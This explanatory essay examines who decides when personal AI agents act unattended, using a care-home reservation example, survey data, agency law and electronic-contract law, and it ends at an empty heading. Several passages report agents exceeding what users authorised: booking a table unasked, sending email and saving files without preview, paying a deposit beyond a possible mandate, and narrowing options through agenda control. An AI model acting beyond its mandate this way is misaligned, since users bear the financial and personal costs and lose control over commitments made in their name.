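# Delegating consequential decisions to AI agents that act while the user is away

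## What a personal AI agent does while its user is away

An AI agent is a language model (a program that produces text) that is given a goal and a set of tools, and that chooses and carries out a series of steps by itself. The tools are ordinary software, such as a web search, a calendar, an email account or a payment service. A *personal agent* works for one person and has access to that person's accounts, files or money. Unlike a chatbot, which answers a question and then does nothing until its user types again, an agent can keep working for minutes or hours after the user has shut the laptop. Some people now describe a task to an agent, leave, and come back to the agent's report on what it did.

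Leaving a task with an agent is a form of *delegation*, which means giving another party the authority to carry out a task, including some choice about how. No instruction can settle every choice in advance, and the choices left to the agent make up its *discretion*. Most of them are trivial, such as which search terms to try or which page to open first. Some are *consequential decisions*, meaning choices that have high stakes, are hard to reverse, or affect other people.

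### From the request to the report

An agent runs in a loop. A program sends the model the user's request and a description of the available tools. The model only produces text, so the program carries out any action, including those on the web or at the user's bank. If the text is in the agreed format for a tool call, such as searching the web or opening a file, the program runs the tool, adds the result to the text so far, and sends it all back to the model for the next step. The loop ends when the model produces an answer instead of another tool call.

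An agent can repeat this loop many times on one instruction. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's programming agent. Each user message led to around ten actions on average, and sometimes more than a hundred. According to a classifier, users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only about 20% of those about how to do it. Anthropic excluded runs with nobody present, where users would presumably make an even smaller share of the decisions.

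A model's *context* is all the input it has at a given step (the request, the tool results and its own earlier text), and it has a maximum length. Hundreds of documents will not fit, so an agent that has to read that many usually divides the work among *sub-agents*, which are agents it starts to do part of the task and report back.

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes one such arrangement. A lead agent receives the user's question, plans an approach and saves the plan separately, because it might otherwise drop out of the context as the work grows. The lead agent then starts several sub-agents and gives each an objective, a format for the answer, advice on tools and sources, and limits on what to cover. The sub-agents work in parallel, each checking its search results for gaps and searching again before reporting its findings. The lead agent combines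 these findings and either starts more sub-agents or stops. A final agent adds citations to the draft, and the user receives the finished report. In Anthropic's internal test, this arrangement did 90.2% better than a single agent. It uses about fifteen times as much text as an ordinary chat.

A sub-agent normally begins without the conversation that led to it. Willison (2025), a programmer who has followed these tools closely, describes it as a separate agent with a fresh context that solves one problem and returns the answer to the lead agent. According to Anthropic's current documentation, the lead agent passes down only a written assignment, which has to include any file name, earlier decision or special condition that the sub-agent needs. Only the sub-agent's final message returns, and the lead agent may summarise that message for the user. A condition that the user mentioned can therefore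 be missing from the assignment, and the user may never see a doubt that the sub-agent recorded. Developers can also choose a variant, the fork, which starts with a copy of the whole conversation.

A lead agent uses discretion when it writes assignments for its sub-agents. In early versions of its system, Anthropic let the lead agent write short ones such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One sub-agent studied the car industry's chip crisis of 2021, while two others both investigated the supply chains of 2025. Human testers also noticed that the agents kept choosing pages written to rank well in search engines over more authoritative sources such as academic papers. No user had asked for this division of work or this choice of sources. The engineers improved the results with more detailed assignments and advice on judging sources.

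In the system that Anthropic documents, a sub-agent can also start sub-agents of its own, and the model decides when to start them and how many. Developers can cap the number of levels of sub-agents, the number of agents running at once and the total spending. They can also withhold tools, so that a sub-agent can read documents but not change them. These limits hold whatever text the model produces, whereas an instruction to limit its use of sub-agents and money only makes the model more likely to do so.

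### Jack Clark's hike

*Import AI 441*, a January 2026 essay by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, describes how he set several research agents to work from a coffee shop before dawn and then went hiking in the hills. While he hiked, the agents went through, by his estimate, thousands of research papers, collected data and wrote reports. When he had a phone signal again, he read the results: trends in the progress of machine intelligence, charts of solar panel prices over time, and an analysis of the forces for and against putting seatbelts in cars. He estimated that each would have taken him perhaps a week.

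He did the same on the way to a talk at Stanford. He started the agents before getting into the car, slept during the ride, and read their analysis on his phone while walking across the campus. The next day he had an agent build what he calls an interface to his own brain, a search system for his newsletter archive. He wrote the essay while the agent worked, and watched it "occasionally". The agent took under an hour to finish a job he had been trying to get done for years.

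Clark writes that he will probably build some "lieutenant agents" to hand out work while he sleeps. At present he chooses each topic himself. With a lieutenant, he would choose a general direction, and an agent would turn it into tasks for other agents. He expects to have agents before long that work from a high-level impression of his personality and goals. In August 2026, OpenAI was testing something similar, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Is Developing a 'Persistent' AI Agent* (2026), which relays a report in *Wired*. In the mode being tested, OpenAI's agent Codex would keep working until the user put it "to sleep", and would create follow-up tasks for itself from what it had stored about the user. OpenAI had not released the mode at that point.

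The essay is good evidence of what it is like to work this way, but weaker evidence of how well the approach works. Clark helps run a company that sells such agents. He reads research papers every week and is impressed by the reports, so his estimate of the labour saved deserves some weight. But he does not say that he checked the reports against the papers, which would have been very hard to do from a phone on a hillside.

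Clark's agents produced analyses, and the archive project added some new software to his own computer. More important here, nothing they did in the essay committed him to anything. No agent bought a solar panel, wrote to a seatbelt manufacturer or promised anyone a lecture. If the seatbelt report was wrong, the error had no effect until Clark believed it, repeated it or acted on it, and he could still catch it at any of those points.

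### Paying, sending and deleting

That protection is lost once an agent has tools that act on the world outside the user's files. The agent makes a payment in much the same way as it runs a search. The model writes a line in the required format, a program carries it out, and a result comes back. But a search changes nothing, while a payment moves money to somebody who may be entitled to keep it, a message changes what its reader believes or expects, and a deleted file may have no copy. The user can still read the report, which was the safeguard in Clark's case, but only after the agent has acted. According to the National Law Review's *AI Agents Need More Than Curiosity*, an agent acting for someone may need that person's accounts and payment details, along with permission to make purchases, which raises the stakes of the agent's autonomy.

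Irreversible actions still seem to be a small part of what agents do. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 tool calls made through the company's service for developers. It estimated that 0.8% of them, or about 8,000, were irreversible, such as emailing a customer, and that 73% involved a human in some way. These figures warrant some caution because Claude, the company's own model, classified the calls, and nearly half came from software engineering, where programmers can usually restore an earlier version of their work. The irreversible share could well be higher in a person's private affairs.

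People who run agents every day draw the line in different places, and not always where one would predict. Ryan Junee, who runs three companies largely through agents, gives an account of four months of this in Junee (2026), in *What the agents actually did*. His agents draft his emails, but he does not yet let them send any. Yet he has had them build and publish advertising campaigns on Google and Meta, which put his companies' claims before strangers and ordinarily cost money. He describes the principle behind his system as the agent doing the grinding and the human doing the deciding. It is an attractive principle, although publishing an advertisement involves a good many decisions about wording, audience and price. (Junee is turning the system into a product and sells advice on it, so his is not a disinterested account.)

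### How long agents work alone, and for how many people

Most unattended work is still brief. In Claude Code sessions around the start of 2026, Anthropic found that the agent typically worked for about 45 seconds before it stopped, and for more than 45 minutes only in the longest 0.1% of cases. Dedicated users run agents for much longer. Junee reports that his system started 118 agents in one unbroken six-hour stretch, and more than 1,100 in a single week. Agents can probably handle more than most users give them. Anthropic cites an estimate by METR, a group that measures what AI models can do, that Claude Opus 4.5, an earlier Anthropic model, succeeds half the time at tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. Those hours measure the difficulty of the task, not the agent's running time.

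Estimates of how many people have a personal agent depend heavily on what counts as an agent. *40% of Americans would let AI agents act for them* (Rijo, 2026) cites a survey of 7,675 people in which 8% of US adults used agentic AI. *SEON survey on consumer trust in AI agents* (The Paypers) reports an online poll of 2,026 adults, run in October 2026 by the fraud-prevention company SEON, in which 68% used an AI agent every week for a personal task. The 68% figure is hard to believe if "agent" means software that carries out a series of steps by itself, because *Why Don't Some People Use Chatbots?* (Pew Research Center, 2026) found in February that 51% of US adults never used even a chatbot. Many of SEON's respondents presumably had a chatbot or a voice assistant in mind, so the 8% figure is the better guide.

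People are less willing to delegate to an AI when money is involved. YouGov found that 56% of Americans would not let an AI shop for them at all, and another 24% would insist on approving every transaction. Most Americans therefore say they would not let an agent pay while they are out of reach, although the technology already allows it.

### The care home

Suppose a woman asks her personal agent one morning to find a care home for her father, and to reserve a place if one home is clearly best. Then she leaves for a day's hike.

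The agent starts four sub-agents, which together screen 60 homes. The lead agent compares their findings and chooses one home. By evening it has paid a deposit of 2,000 euros, and the woman has a two-page report.

In March she had told the agent that her father must live within half an hour of her brother, but she did not repeat this in her request on the morning of the hike. If the lead agent left it out of the four assignments, no sub-agent could take it into account.

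All this could happen with no criminal involved and every tool working as its makers intended, and the home may even be a good one. The choice is still consequential because the stakes are high, the deposit may be hard to recover, and the person most affected is her father, who gave the agent no instructions.

She asked for a home that was clearly best, and her agent applied that standard to 60 homes. Who chose this one? If it turns out badly, who must answer to her father, and who bears the loss of the 2,000 euros? What does she know about the other 59 homes after reading two pages? If her brother calls that night to ask why she picked this home, she will fluently give him the reasons she has just read, but which of them are her own?

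## Who made the decision

No human compared the care home that the agent reserved with the other 59. To work out who chose it, it helps to split the decision into five parts: setting the goal, finding the options, discarding the unsuitable ones, ranking the rest, and committing to one by signing or paying. After that commitment, the other options are gone or harder to get back.

Designers of automated systems have long used a similar division. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) separates four functions that a machine can take over independently: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. For a personal agent, the list has to start earlier, with choosing the goal, because a family looking for a care home often does not yet know what it wants. Discarding options also has to be listed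 separately from ranking them, because a user may read about the homes her agent ranked low but will seldom hear of those it discarded.

A few words in the request determine how many of the five parts the woman keeps.

| Part of the decision | "List the homes" | "Recommend one" | "Reserve if one is clearly best" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the goal | User | User, with gaps that the agent fills | User, with gaps that the agent fills |
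| Finding options | Agent | Agent | Agent |
| Discarding options | User | Agent | Agent |
| Ranking the rest | User | Agent | Agent |
| Committing | User | User | Agent, if it judges one home clearly best |

The table slightly overstates the user's share of the decision. Even an agent that only lists homes has to stop searching at some point, which excludes the 61st home. The word "best" left more for the agent to decide, because the woman did not say how to weigh the fee against the quality of the nursing or the length of the drive. The agent had to choose those weights before it could rank the homes, so it helped set the goal. It also decided how far ahead a home had to be to count as "clearly" best.

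Parasuraman and colleagues also give a scale of ten levels, on which the computer first offers a full set of options, then narrows it to a few, then recommends one. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Shneiderman (2020) objects that such a scale implies that more automation always means less human control. The care home example supports his objection. The woman could have told the agent to discard any home more than half an hour from her brother and to list each discarded home with the reason. The agent would have done at least as much work, and she would have kept far more control over the decision.

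### Delegation and discretion

Delegation means giving an agent both the authority to act without asking again and discretion over at least one choice that affects the result. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of how delegation to agents fails, defines delegation by that authority alone and adds that vague instructions give agents more discretion.

Authority and discretion can come apart:

- **Using a tool** involves neither. When the woman sorts a spreadsheet of homes by price, she picks the column, and the software does nothing until she clicks.
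- **Taking advice** gives the adviser discretion without authority. A social worker who recommends a home may have weighed a dozen things, but nothing happens until the family acts.
- **A standing order** gives authority without discretion. The bank pays the care home on the first of every month and has nothing to settle.

*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) draws the same line between advice and delegation. An agent given a whole task may also plan and carry out the actions. The same software can do either, depending on what the user types. Some cases are borderline, such as "Book the cheapest home with a free room", which is nearly a standing order but still leaves the agent to decide whether a shared room counts.

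*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, defines *intelligent delegation* as a sequence of decisions about who does which task, combined with a transfer of authority, responsibility and accountability. The delegating party also specifies roles and boundaries, makes its intent clear, and has some means of establishing trust in the party that takes on the task. The definition excludes tasks simple enough for an ordinary subroutine. The paper distinguishes *atomic execution*, where the agent follows a strict specification for a narrow task, from *open-ended delegation*, where it may break up the objective and pursue its own sub-goals. An agent may also be given the task of delegating to others.

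The care home example shows why the additions are needed. "Screen these fifteen homes for price and inspection results" is a good task assignment, but it doesn't state the intent, so a sub-agent that receives it cannot know that the family wants the father near his son. The definition describes how delegation should work. In practice, an agent can receive authority without the other elements, and the woman's agent received little more than authority.

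### The case that the user decided

One answer to the question of who chose the home is that the woman did:

1. She set the goal: a care home for her father, with a reservation if one home was clearly best.
2. She gave the agent the power to pursue that goal, including the power to pay.
3. The agent used that power for that goal.
4. When one party acts for another's goal, with power that the other granted, the decision belongs to the party that set the goal and granted the power.
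5. So the woman decided on this home.

People reason like this every day. A man who sends a friend to an auction to bid up to 300 euros for a lamp cannot afterwards tell the auctioneer that the purchase was his friend's idea. But the auction shows that a choice can bind him, which is different from his having made it. (Premise 3 is also open to doubt if the agent ignored the condition about the brother; the limits of its authority are a separate matter.)

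Premise 4 is the weak one. The woman decided that the agent should reserve a home if it found a clear winner, but the agent decided which home to reserve, and she may never have heard of that home. Similarly, a diner who orders the chef's menu decides to eat whatever the chef chooses.

Premise 4 also makes the word "decided" too broad, because it would cover anything that follows from a request. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines a user as whoever issues the initial request for an agent's services, whether human or AI. On that definition, the lead agent is a user of its four sub-agents. It set their goals and gave them their tools, so by premise 4 it made all their decisions. By the same reasoning, the woman made all the lead agent's decisions and therefore the sub-agents' too, including which web page one of them opened first.

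### The case that the agent decided

The opposite answer starts from the selection itself:

1. To decide among options is to weigh them and settle which one to take.
2. The woman's request left several homes open.
3. The agent weighed those homes and settled on one.
4. Nobody else did.
5. So the agent decided on this home.

Premise 1 requires weighing in order to exclude coins and dice, which can also settle a matter. The agent would probably have picked another home if the fees or inspection results had been different, whereas a coin would have fallen the same way. In a 2026 working paper about both people and AI systems, the computer scientist Joyce Chai and the philosopher Peter Railton describe agency broadly, as the capacity to act upon the world and upon or with other agents. Software that pays a deposit has that capacity. Someone could reasonably require that a decider also care how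 things turn out, but anyone who rejects premise 3 on that ground has to accept that nobody chose this home, which is a strange thing to believe when 60 were compared. Using "decide" without that requirement is enough to say where the selection took place, and it makes no claim about consciousness or blame.

Premise 2 does not hold for every request. If the woman had asked for the cheapest home with an available single room, her request would have determined the answer, and the agent would only have had to find it. So the argument applies only to the extent that the request leaves the choice to the agent.

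### Reminders, single options and payments

In *Does the human still make the decision?*, Blaker (2026) describes a case where an AI agent seems to make a decision but doesn't. A forgetful man tells his agent about his friend Ann's birthday. Two weeks later, the agent reminds him and adds that he should wish her well. He does, and Ann is delighted until he admits that his agent told him to. Blaker then imagines that the man had typed the same instruction into an ordinary calendar. The reminder still feels wrong, even though he wrote it himself.

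Under the five-part division, the man made this decision. He set the goal when he passed on the date, and he committed when he sent the message. The agent chose some wording and had no options to select from. Ann was presumably upset about something else, that the man had outsourced remembering her birthday, which is part of the kindness. A message phrased as an order is therefore poor evidence that its sender made the decision.

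An agent that offers a single option is harder to judge. Suppose the agent had found one home and asked the woman to approve it. She would make the "final decision", to use a phrase officials like, but Blaker, who builds software in government, argues that earlier steps fix the scope of any final decision. His example is a public consultation, in which people write in with their views on a policy and software sorts the replies by theme. Several ways of sorting them are defensible, and each could give ministers a different picture of what the public wants. In the interview published as RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), the policy researcher Benjamin Boudreaux calls this sort of influence *agenda control*. The AI shapes which options people see without casting a vote, and people do not know about the options it has left out.

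The woman's veto still helps determine which home is chosen if she would refuse most homes and knows enough about this one to judge it. It has almost no effect if she would have said yes to any of the ten best. Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override an AI's recommendation. This is a sensible check, although a low rate could also mean that the recommendations are good.

In a footnote, Blaker offers a more exact test. He argues that if people have lost agency, the whole spread of outcomes will shift. One changed outcome proves nothing, because different people would reach different conclusions anyway. But the test would miss an agent that imitated the woman's taste perfectly, because the spread would stay the same even though she had not chosen the home.

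Some agents commit the user before reporting back, as the woman's did. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (2026), which draws on posts by users of the personal agent OpenClaw, notes that users get a spending alert only after the money is spent. The woman's evening report is an alert of this kind. If the home refunds deposits for a fortnight, she can still decide whether to keep the place, but otherwise she only learns what the agent decided.

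Users seem to think the decision to commit to an action is theirs. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students using a general-purpose agent, participants gave the agent wide latitude for advice and low-stakes work but wanted to confirm anything irreversible that other people would see. They regretted delegating when the agent acted without authorisation, rather than when its output was wrong.

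These cases suggest that the two arguments are about different questions. The woman decided that there should be a reservation if there was a clear winner, and the agent decided that there was one and which home it was. When her brother asks why she picked this home, the accurate reply is that the agent picked it.

### Is the decision spread over everyone involved?

On a third view, the decision belongs to no single party, because the user, the lead agent, the sub-agents and the developer all contributed to it. This view has some merit. A sub-agent that misread a fee could have ruled out a good home before the lead agent saw it. The developer's instructions on judging sources could have given inspection reports more weight than online reviews, or the reverse. The woman could have changed the result by adding one clause to her request.

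Stated like that, the view identifies what each party could have done differently and what would have followed, and it shows that the parties' shares in the decision are unequal. Tomašev and colleagues borrow a term from management theory, the *zone of indifference*, for the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without scrutiny. They say current AI models comply with almost any request that does not trigger a safety rule, so a small misunderstanding can pass down a chain of agents without any of them questioning it. The sub-agents therefore probably decided less than one would expect from how many there were.

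But the lead agent compared this home with the runner-up. Attributing the decision equally to all four parties hides that fact, so it doesn't explain why the agent reserved this home instead of the other. It also makes it harder to work out who must answer for the result.

Social choice theory, the mathematics of group decisions, offers a more exact way to describe who made a decision. In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) describe decisions in terms of *decisive coalitions*, groups whose members can together settle the outcome. They propose tracking how these coalitions are distributed, how small the smallest are, and who is in them.

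The model concerns collective decisions, but it also applies to the care home. Under "recommend one", the agent cannot reserve a home without the woman, and she depends on the agent to learn about homes she has never heard of. For most of the 60 homes, the smallest decisive coalition is therefore the woman and the agent. Under "reserve if one is clearly best", it is the lead agent alone while she is out walking. A sub-agent can block a home by leaving it out, but it cannot get one reserved. Applied this way, the third view is worth keeping because it gives different answers for different instructions.

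### How much of the choosing is left after a shortlist

If the agent had instead narrowed the 60 homes to three and let the woman choose among them, how much of the selection would have been hers?

One way to measure it is to count halvings. Picking one item out of *n* equally likely ones takes log₂(*n*) yes-or-no answers, or *bits*, if each answer halves the field. The amounts add up over successive cuts:

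- 60 homes to 1: log₂(60) ≈ 5.91 bits
- 60 homes to 3, by the agent: log₂(60/3) = log₂(20) ≈ 4.32 bits
- 3 homes to 1, by the woman: log₂(3) ≈ 1.58 bits

Her share is log₂(3)/log₂(60), or about 27 percent. The agent did the other 73 percent before she saw anything.

Research on shopping gives a similar figure. Marketing scholars call the few products that a buyer seriously compares the *consideration set*. *Consider or Choose?* (Akchen and Mitrofanov, 2023) reports that John Hauser found in 1978 that a model with consideration sets could explain up to 78 percent of the variation in what customers chose. *Non-Compensatory (and Compensatory) Models of Consideration-Set Decisions* (Hauser, Ding and Gaskin, 2009) puts the result at 80 percent of the uncertainty. The sets are small, averaging 3.9 brands for deodorant and 3.3 for frozen dinners. Akchen and Mitrofanov also built a model in which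 the customer picks at random from the set. On real grocery data, it predicted purchases about as well as much more elaborate models.

The resemblance to 73 percent is a coincidence, since Hauser measured how well one can predict purchases, and the care-home figure is simple arithmetic. The shoppers also drew up their own shortlists. In Akchen and Mitrofanov's example, a customer on a travel site asks for three-star hotels rated at least 7 and priced between 150 and 200 dollars a night, which reduces 500 hotels to three. The software applies the filters, but the customer is the one narrowing the list because she chose every criterion.

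The same goes for the woman's rule about her brother. If it alone reduced 60 homes to 15, it would account for two bits, or 34 percent of the selection. Adding her final choice among three homes would bring her share to about 61 percent. By leaving the rule out, the agent would have taken control of about a third of the selection, a part she had already done in March.

These percentages don't measure how important each part of the decision was. The formula treats all the homes as equally likely choices, which they never are. If 57 of the 60 were full, the agent's 73 percent came only from ruling out homes with no vacancies, and the whole difficult choice was left to her. The result also depends on how many homes the search found. If it had started with 600, her share would fall from 27 to 17 percent, though she would be choosing among the same three homes. The 27 percent is a useful reminder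 that choosing from a shortlist is different from choosing from everything, but it doesn't show whether the agent discarded the home her father would have liked best.

### Decisions that one might keep

High stakes, irreversibility and effects on other people make a choice consequential in different ways. Irreversibility means little by itself. Tomašev and colleagues class sending an external email as irreversible, along with making a financial trade and deleting a database, but most emails do no harm. How much an irreversible action matters depends on the loss that remains after the best available repair. If the home will refund the deposit, the family may lose less by paying it than by giving up a place elsewhere in the meantime. The effect on other people raises a different problem, because the woman was delegating a choice that was partly her father's.

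*Who Are We Recommending To?* (2026), a paper on recommender systems for agents, also considers whether the user can state her preferences in advance or forms them by looking at the options. It would let agents decide and pay by themselves where preferences are explicit, results are easy to verify and stakes are low. Choosing a care home meets none of these conditions well. The woman may discover only on a visit that noise at mealtimes bothers her more than the fee, and she could not have put that in her request.

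Tomašev and colleagues doubt that we will ever choose to let agents make moral decisions, because current agents are so poor at them. But agents may improve. A better reason for refusing to delegate some decisions is that their value comes partly from a particular person making them, as it did with Ann's birthday greeting. The father may want his daughter to have thought about where he will live, and an agent cannot give him that, however well it chooses. Public decisions raise a parallel concern about legitimacy, and Moon and Boudreaux recommend considering minimum levels of human participation in democratic government, military operations and critical infrastructure.

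People's stated wishes give this some support. Wheeler and colleagues surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI, asking about 45 everyday tasks. Respondents were more willing to delegate travel and communication than matters of physical or mental health, and those who feared a less fulfilling life wanted less automation. Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people often want to stay involved, oversee the work or keep final authority. Their evidence on final authority is weaker than this conclusion suggests. When respondents described in their own words how an AI should do a task, only 8.8 percent of the answers explicitly reserved review, approval or the final say for the user, while 48 percent asked the AI to carry out the task itself. Respondents were also judging imagined agents.

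Shneiderman argues against a general ban on delegating consequential decisions to machines. He points to airbags, anti-lock brakes and implanted defibrillators, which make life-and-death choices because no person could make them in time. He also describes cases where human control is dangerous. Some cars will not start for a driver with too much alcohol on their breath, and jet engines will not go into reverse thrust until a sensor in the landing gear registers that the plane is on the ground. It would be perverse to remove these devices so that a person could decide, so high stakes alone cannot be a reason to require that a person make the decision.

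An airbag, however, has almost no discretion. Its makers fixed the rule and tested it at length, and nothing about its operation depends on inferring what the driver wants. It is more like the bank's standing order than an agent choosing a care home for somebody's father. A better argument for delegating that choice is that the realistic alternative may be a tired daughter searching online late at night, who would look at four homes instead of 60. This is a strong reason to let an agent find homes, and a fairly strong one to let it discard and rank them by criteria she has seen.

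Saving the woman time is a much weaker reason to let the agent commit. Committing takes her very little time, and it is the last point at which she or her father can object before any money is paid. Unless another family was about to take the room, she could have made that part of the decision herself by waiting until evening.

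## What the user authorised, and who pays when the agent exceeds it

The woman's agent could pay 2,000 euros because she had connected it to her payment card. This access was part of the agent's *permission*, meaning everything it was technically able to do. Her *mandate*, meaning what she had authorised, was narrower. It covered finding a care home, and reserving a place if one home was clearly best. Permission often exceeds the mandate because software tends to grant several abilities at once. For example, if a man connects his email account so that an agent can draft his replies, the agent can usually send mail as well.

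Vogel (2026), in *EqualAI CEO*, relays a case from *Forbes* in which the investor Jason Yeh asked an assistant called Instinct to find open dinner reservations. It booked a table, and he faced a $200 cancellation fee. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) explains how such a mistake can get through, using the example of a user who asks for a shirt under $30 and tells the agent not to buy it. Weeks earlier he had approved the agent's access to the shop, and the agent holds an *access token*, a piece of data that the shop's software accepts as proof of that approval. The token still works, so the shop fills the order. The instruction not to buy never leaves the company that runs the agent. In the dispute that follows, the shop can show an order from his account, the agent's provider can show the instruction, and the payment service can show the charge.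 These records are all accurate, but none connects the charge to the task he gave the agent.

The care home is a harder case than the shirt because the woman did not forbid anything that morning. It is unclear whether "reserve" covered paying a deposit and, if so, how large a deposit. It is also uncertain whether any home was clearly best, and whether the half-hour condition she set in March about her brother still applied. The agent may have exceeded what she authorised on any of these points.

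### Regret about an email the agent was told to send

Users may think they have authorised less than their words allow. *Assistant or Actor?* uses the term *delegation regret* for a user's regret over an unauthorised action. The researchers paid 20 computer science undergraduates at Virginia Tech $20 each to spend about 45 minutes on five tasks with the agent OpenClaw, using invented documents and a test email account. After each task, the students rated the agent on seven scales from 1 to 5 and described what had seemed confusing or risky. Three of the seven average ratings are shown here.

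| Task | Success | Trust | Wish to approve first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check files before submitting coursework | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

All 20 students commented that the agent had sent the email without asking, and 18 wanted a preview, even though the task was to have an email drafted and sent. One student conceded having told OpenClaw to send it, but still thought that something should have stopped the agent until a person had reviewed the text. The agent did not exceed the literal instruction, but the students seem to have assumed that it would show them the email first.

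The email also had the lowest success rating, so some of the discomfort may have been about its quality. The schedule task is a clearer example of regret despite success. The students rated the result 4.30, but eight of them were surprised that the agent had also saved a file in their folder, sometimes without telling them. That intrusion was very small, though, and the study had no scale for regret, so the researchers inferred it from the ratings and comments.

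They also conclude that high stakes alone do not make people want to approve an action, because the coursework check had the highest stakes and the lowest wish for approval. That evidence is weaker than it looks, since the agent only identified the right file and never submitted it, so there was no action to approve. Every student also did the tasks in the same order, and this version of OpenClaw sends email without showing it first, though many other agents may show it. Still, 20 out of 20 is a striking result, given that no real professor would receive the email.

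If the woman is like these students, she may feel that the agent overstepped by paying, even though she told it to reserve. But the law gives much more weight to what people say and do than to conditions they keep to themselves.

### What agency law would make of an absent user

Agency law covers what happens when a representative exceeds their authority. The person represented is the *principal*, and whoever the representative deals with, such as a seller, is the *third party*. In the United States, the standard summary of this law is the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, which the American Law Institute published in 2006. Courts often follow it, although it is not a statute.

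The Restatement treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it, not as an agent, as Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) explains. A company therefore cannot excuse itself by claiming that its software acted on its own. The same reasoning presumably applies to the woman, and the rules on authority apply to her software only by analogy.

A company, however, can be a legal agent. Consumer Reports' *Empowering Consumers with Personal AI Agents* describes an arrangement in which a company acts for the user under its own identity, instead of giving her software that logs in as her. The company would be her legal agent and might owe her a duty to act with reasonable care and competence. This could matter a lot in a dispute, but a user may find it hard to tell which arrangement she has.

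Under the Restatement, a representative has **actual authority** for an act if he reasonably believes, from what the principal has said or done, that she wants him to do it. That authority includes the steps the task normally requires. If care homes usually take a deposit, authority to reserve a place probably covers paying a deposit of the usual size.

Suppose the woman had sent a human assistant who knew about the condition from March. He could not reasonably believe that she wanted a home an hour from her brother, and forgetting the condition would hardly make his belief reasonable. An assistant who had heard only the morning's request could reasonably have believed it. The AI agent fits neither case neatly, because the condition may have been in its stored notes without ever reaching the text from which the model chose a home. By analogy with the forgetful assistant, the agent lacked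 authority if the condition was available to it.

**Apparent authority** protects the third party. It exists when the third party reasonably believes, because of something the principal said or did, that someone may act for the principal. The care home saw an application in the woman's name and a payment from her card, and had no reason to know about her brother. A principal is usually still bound by a contract if the other party could not have known about a private limit on the representative's authority, so the analogy suggests that the reservation binds her.

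If a human assistant exceeded his instructions, the user would have a claim against him. She cannot sue the software, so she has no equivalent claim unless its provider is liable to her.

**Sub-agents.** A representative who appoints a sub-agent needs authority to do so, and is responsible to the principal for what the sub-agent does. The woman never mentioned sub-agents, but dividing up a search of 60 homes is an ordinary way to do the job, so she arguably authorised it by implication. The representative's responsibility has no equivalent in software, because the lead agent that gave out the four assignments cannot compensate anyone for a bad one.

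**Ratification** is approval after the fact. It makes an unauthorised act count as though the principal had authorised it from the start. A principal can ratify through words or conduct, such as knowingly keeping the benefit. The principal must accept the whole transaction, so the woman could not keep the room and reject the deposit.

Ratification does not normally bind a principal who was missing a material fact and did not realise it. Otherwise, a representative could get approval for almost anything by describing it selectively. Suppose the woman's two-page report does not mention that the home is 50 minutes from her brother, and she reads it and replies "Great, thank you". She has approved the home without knowing that it breaks her condition.

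This protection is limited because it depends on her not knowing that she lacks the fact. A principal who approves despite knowing that her information is incomplete may have accepted the risk, and anyone who reads two pages about 60 homes knows in general that much is missing. A court could perhaps distinguish between knowing that details were left out and suspecting that this particular one was. Ratification also doesn't matter if apparent authority already binds her to the home, because refusing to ratify will not release her.

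**Imputed knowledge** works against her more directly. In dealings with a third party, the law generally treats a principal as knowing any fact her representative knows that is material to the representative's duties. If a sub-agent opened a page stating that deposits are non-refundable, the home could argue by analogy that she knew, even if the sentence never reached the lead agent or her.

The rule is reasonable for third parties, because people could otherwise avoid inconvenient facts by sending others to read the contract. But it cannot sensibly extend to ratification, which should depend on what the user actually knows. An agent always has some record of what it did, so if its knowledge counted as hers, the knowledge requirement would always be met.

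### Contracts made without anyone reading them

US law on electronic transactions reaches a similar result without relying on agency law. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model law in force in nearly every state, defines an *electronic agent* as a program used to start an action or respond to records "without review or action by an individual" (quoted by Consumer Reports). Under section 14, two parties' electronic agents can form a contract even if no person was aware of what they did or of the resulting terms. An electronic agent can also form a contract with a person. In their comments, the drafters anticipated programs that learn from experience and left it to the courts to extend the definition to them.

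Section 14 prevents the woman from arguing that there is no agreement merely because nobody read it. The other side must still show that the act was hers, but UETA lets it use any kind of evidence, including a security procedure that identified her. Dickinson Wright says an order placed by your agent is "probably your agreement". The firm also cites *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), in which a Canadian tribunal held an airline responsible for a wrong answer from its chatbot. But Air Canada chose the chatbot and used it to serve the public. A court could be more lenient with a consumer whose assistant misunderstood her, and the case does not settle that question.

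Section 10 of UETA also has rules on errors. Under one of them, if the two sides have agreed on a procedure for catching errors and only one side follows it, that side can undo the effect of an error that the other would have caught by following it too. Consumer Reports gives the example of a shopper and a retailer who agree on a spending limit for the shopper's agent. If the retailer ignores the limit, the shopper may be able to recover the excess. But the rule requires an agreement made in advance, and few families will have made one with a care home they have never heard of.

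The other rule protects an individual who makes a mistake while dealing with someone else's electronic agent, such as typing 11 instead of 1 on an automated order page. She can undo the result if the page gave her no chance to prevent or correct the error. She must also report the error promptly, return what she received and not have benefited from it.

The woman probably could not use this rule, because it refers to an error by an individual, and she was on a hillside when the agent made the mistake. She might argue that the software is only her instrument, so its mistakes are hers. Even then, the rule probably would not help her, because most payment pages ask the buyer to confirm. That step gives a chance to correct errors, even when only a program is there to click through it.

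### A signed mandate for an absent user

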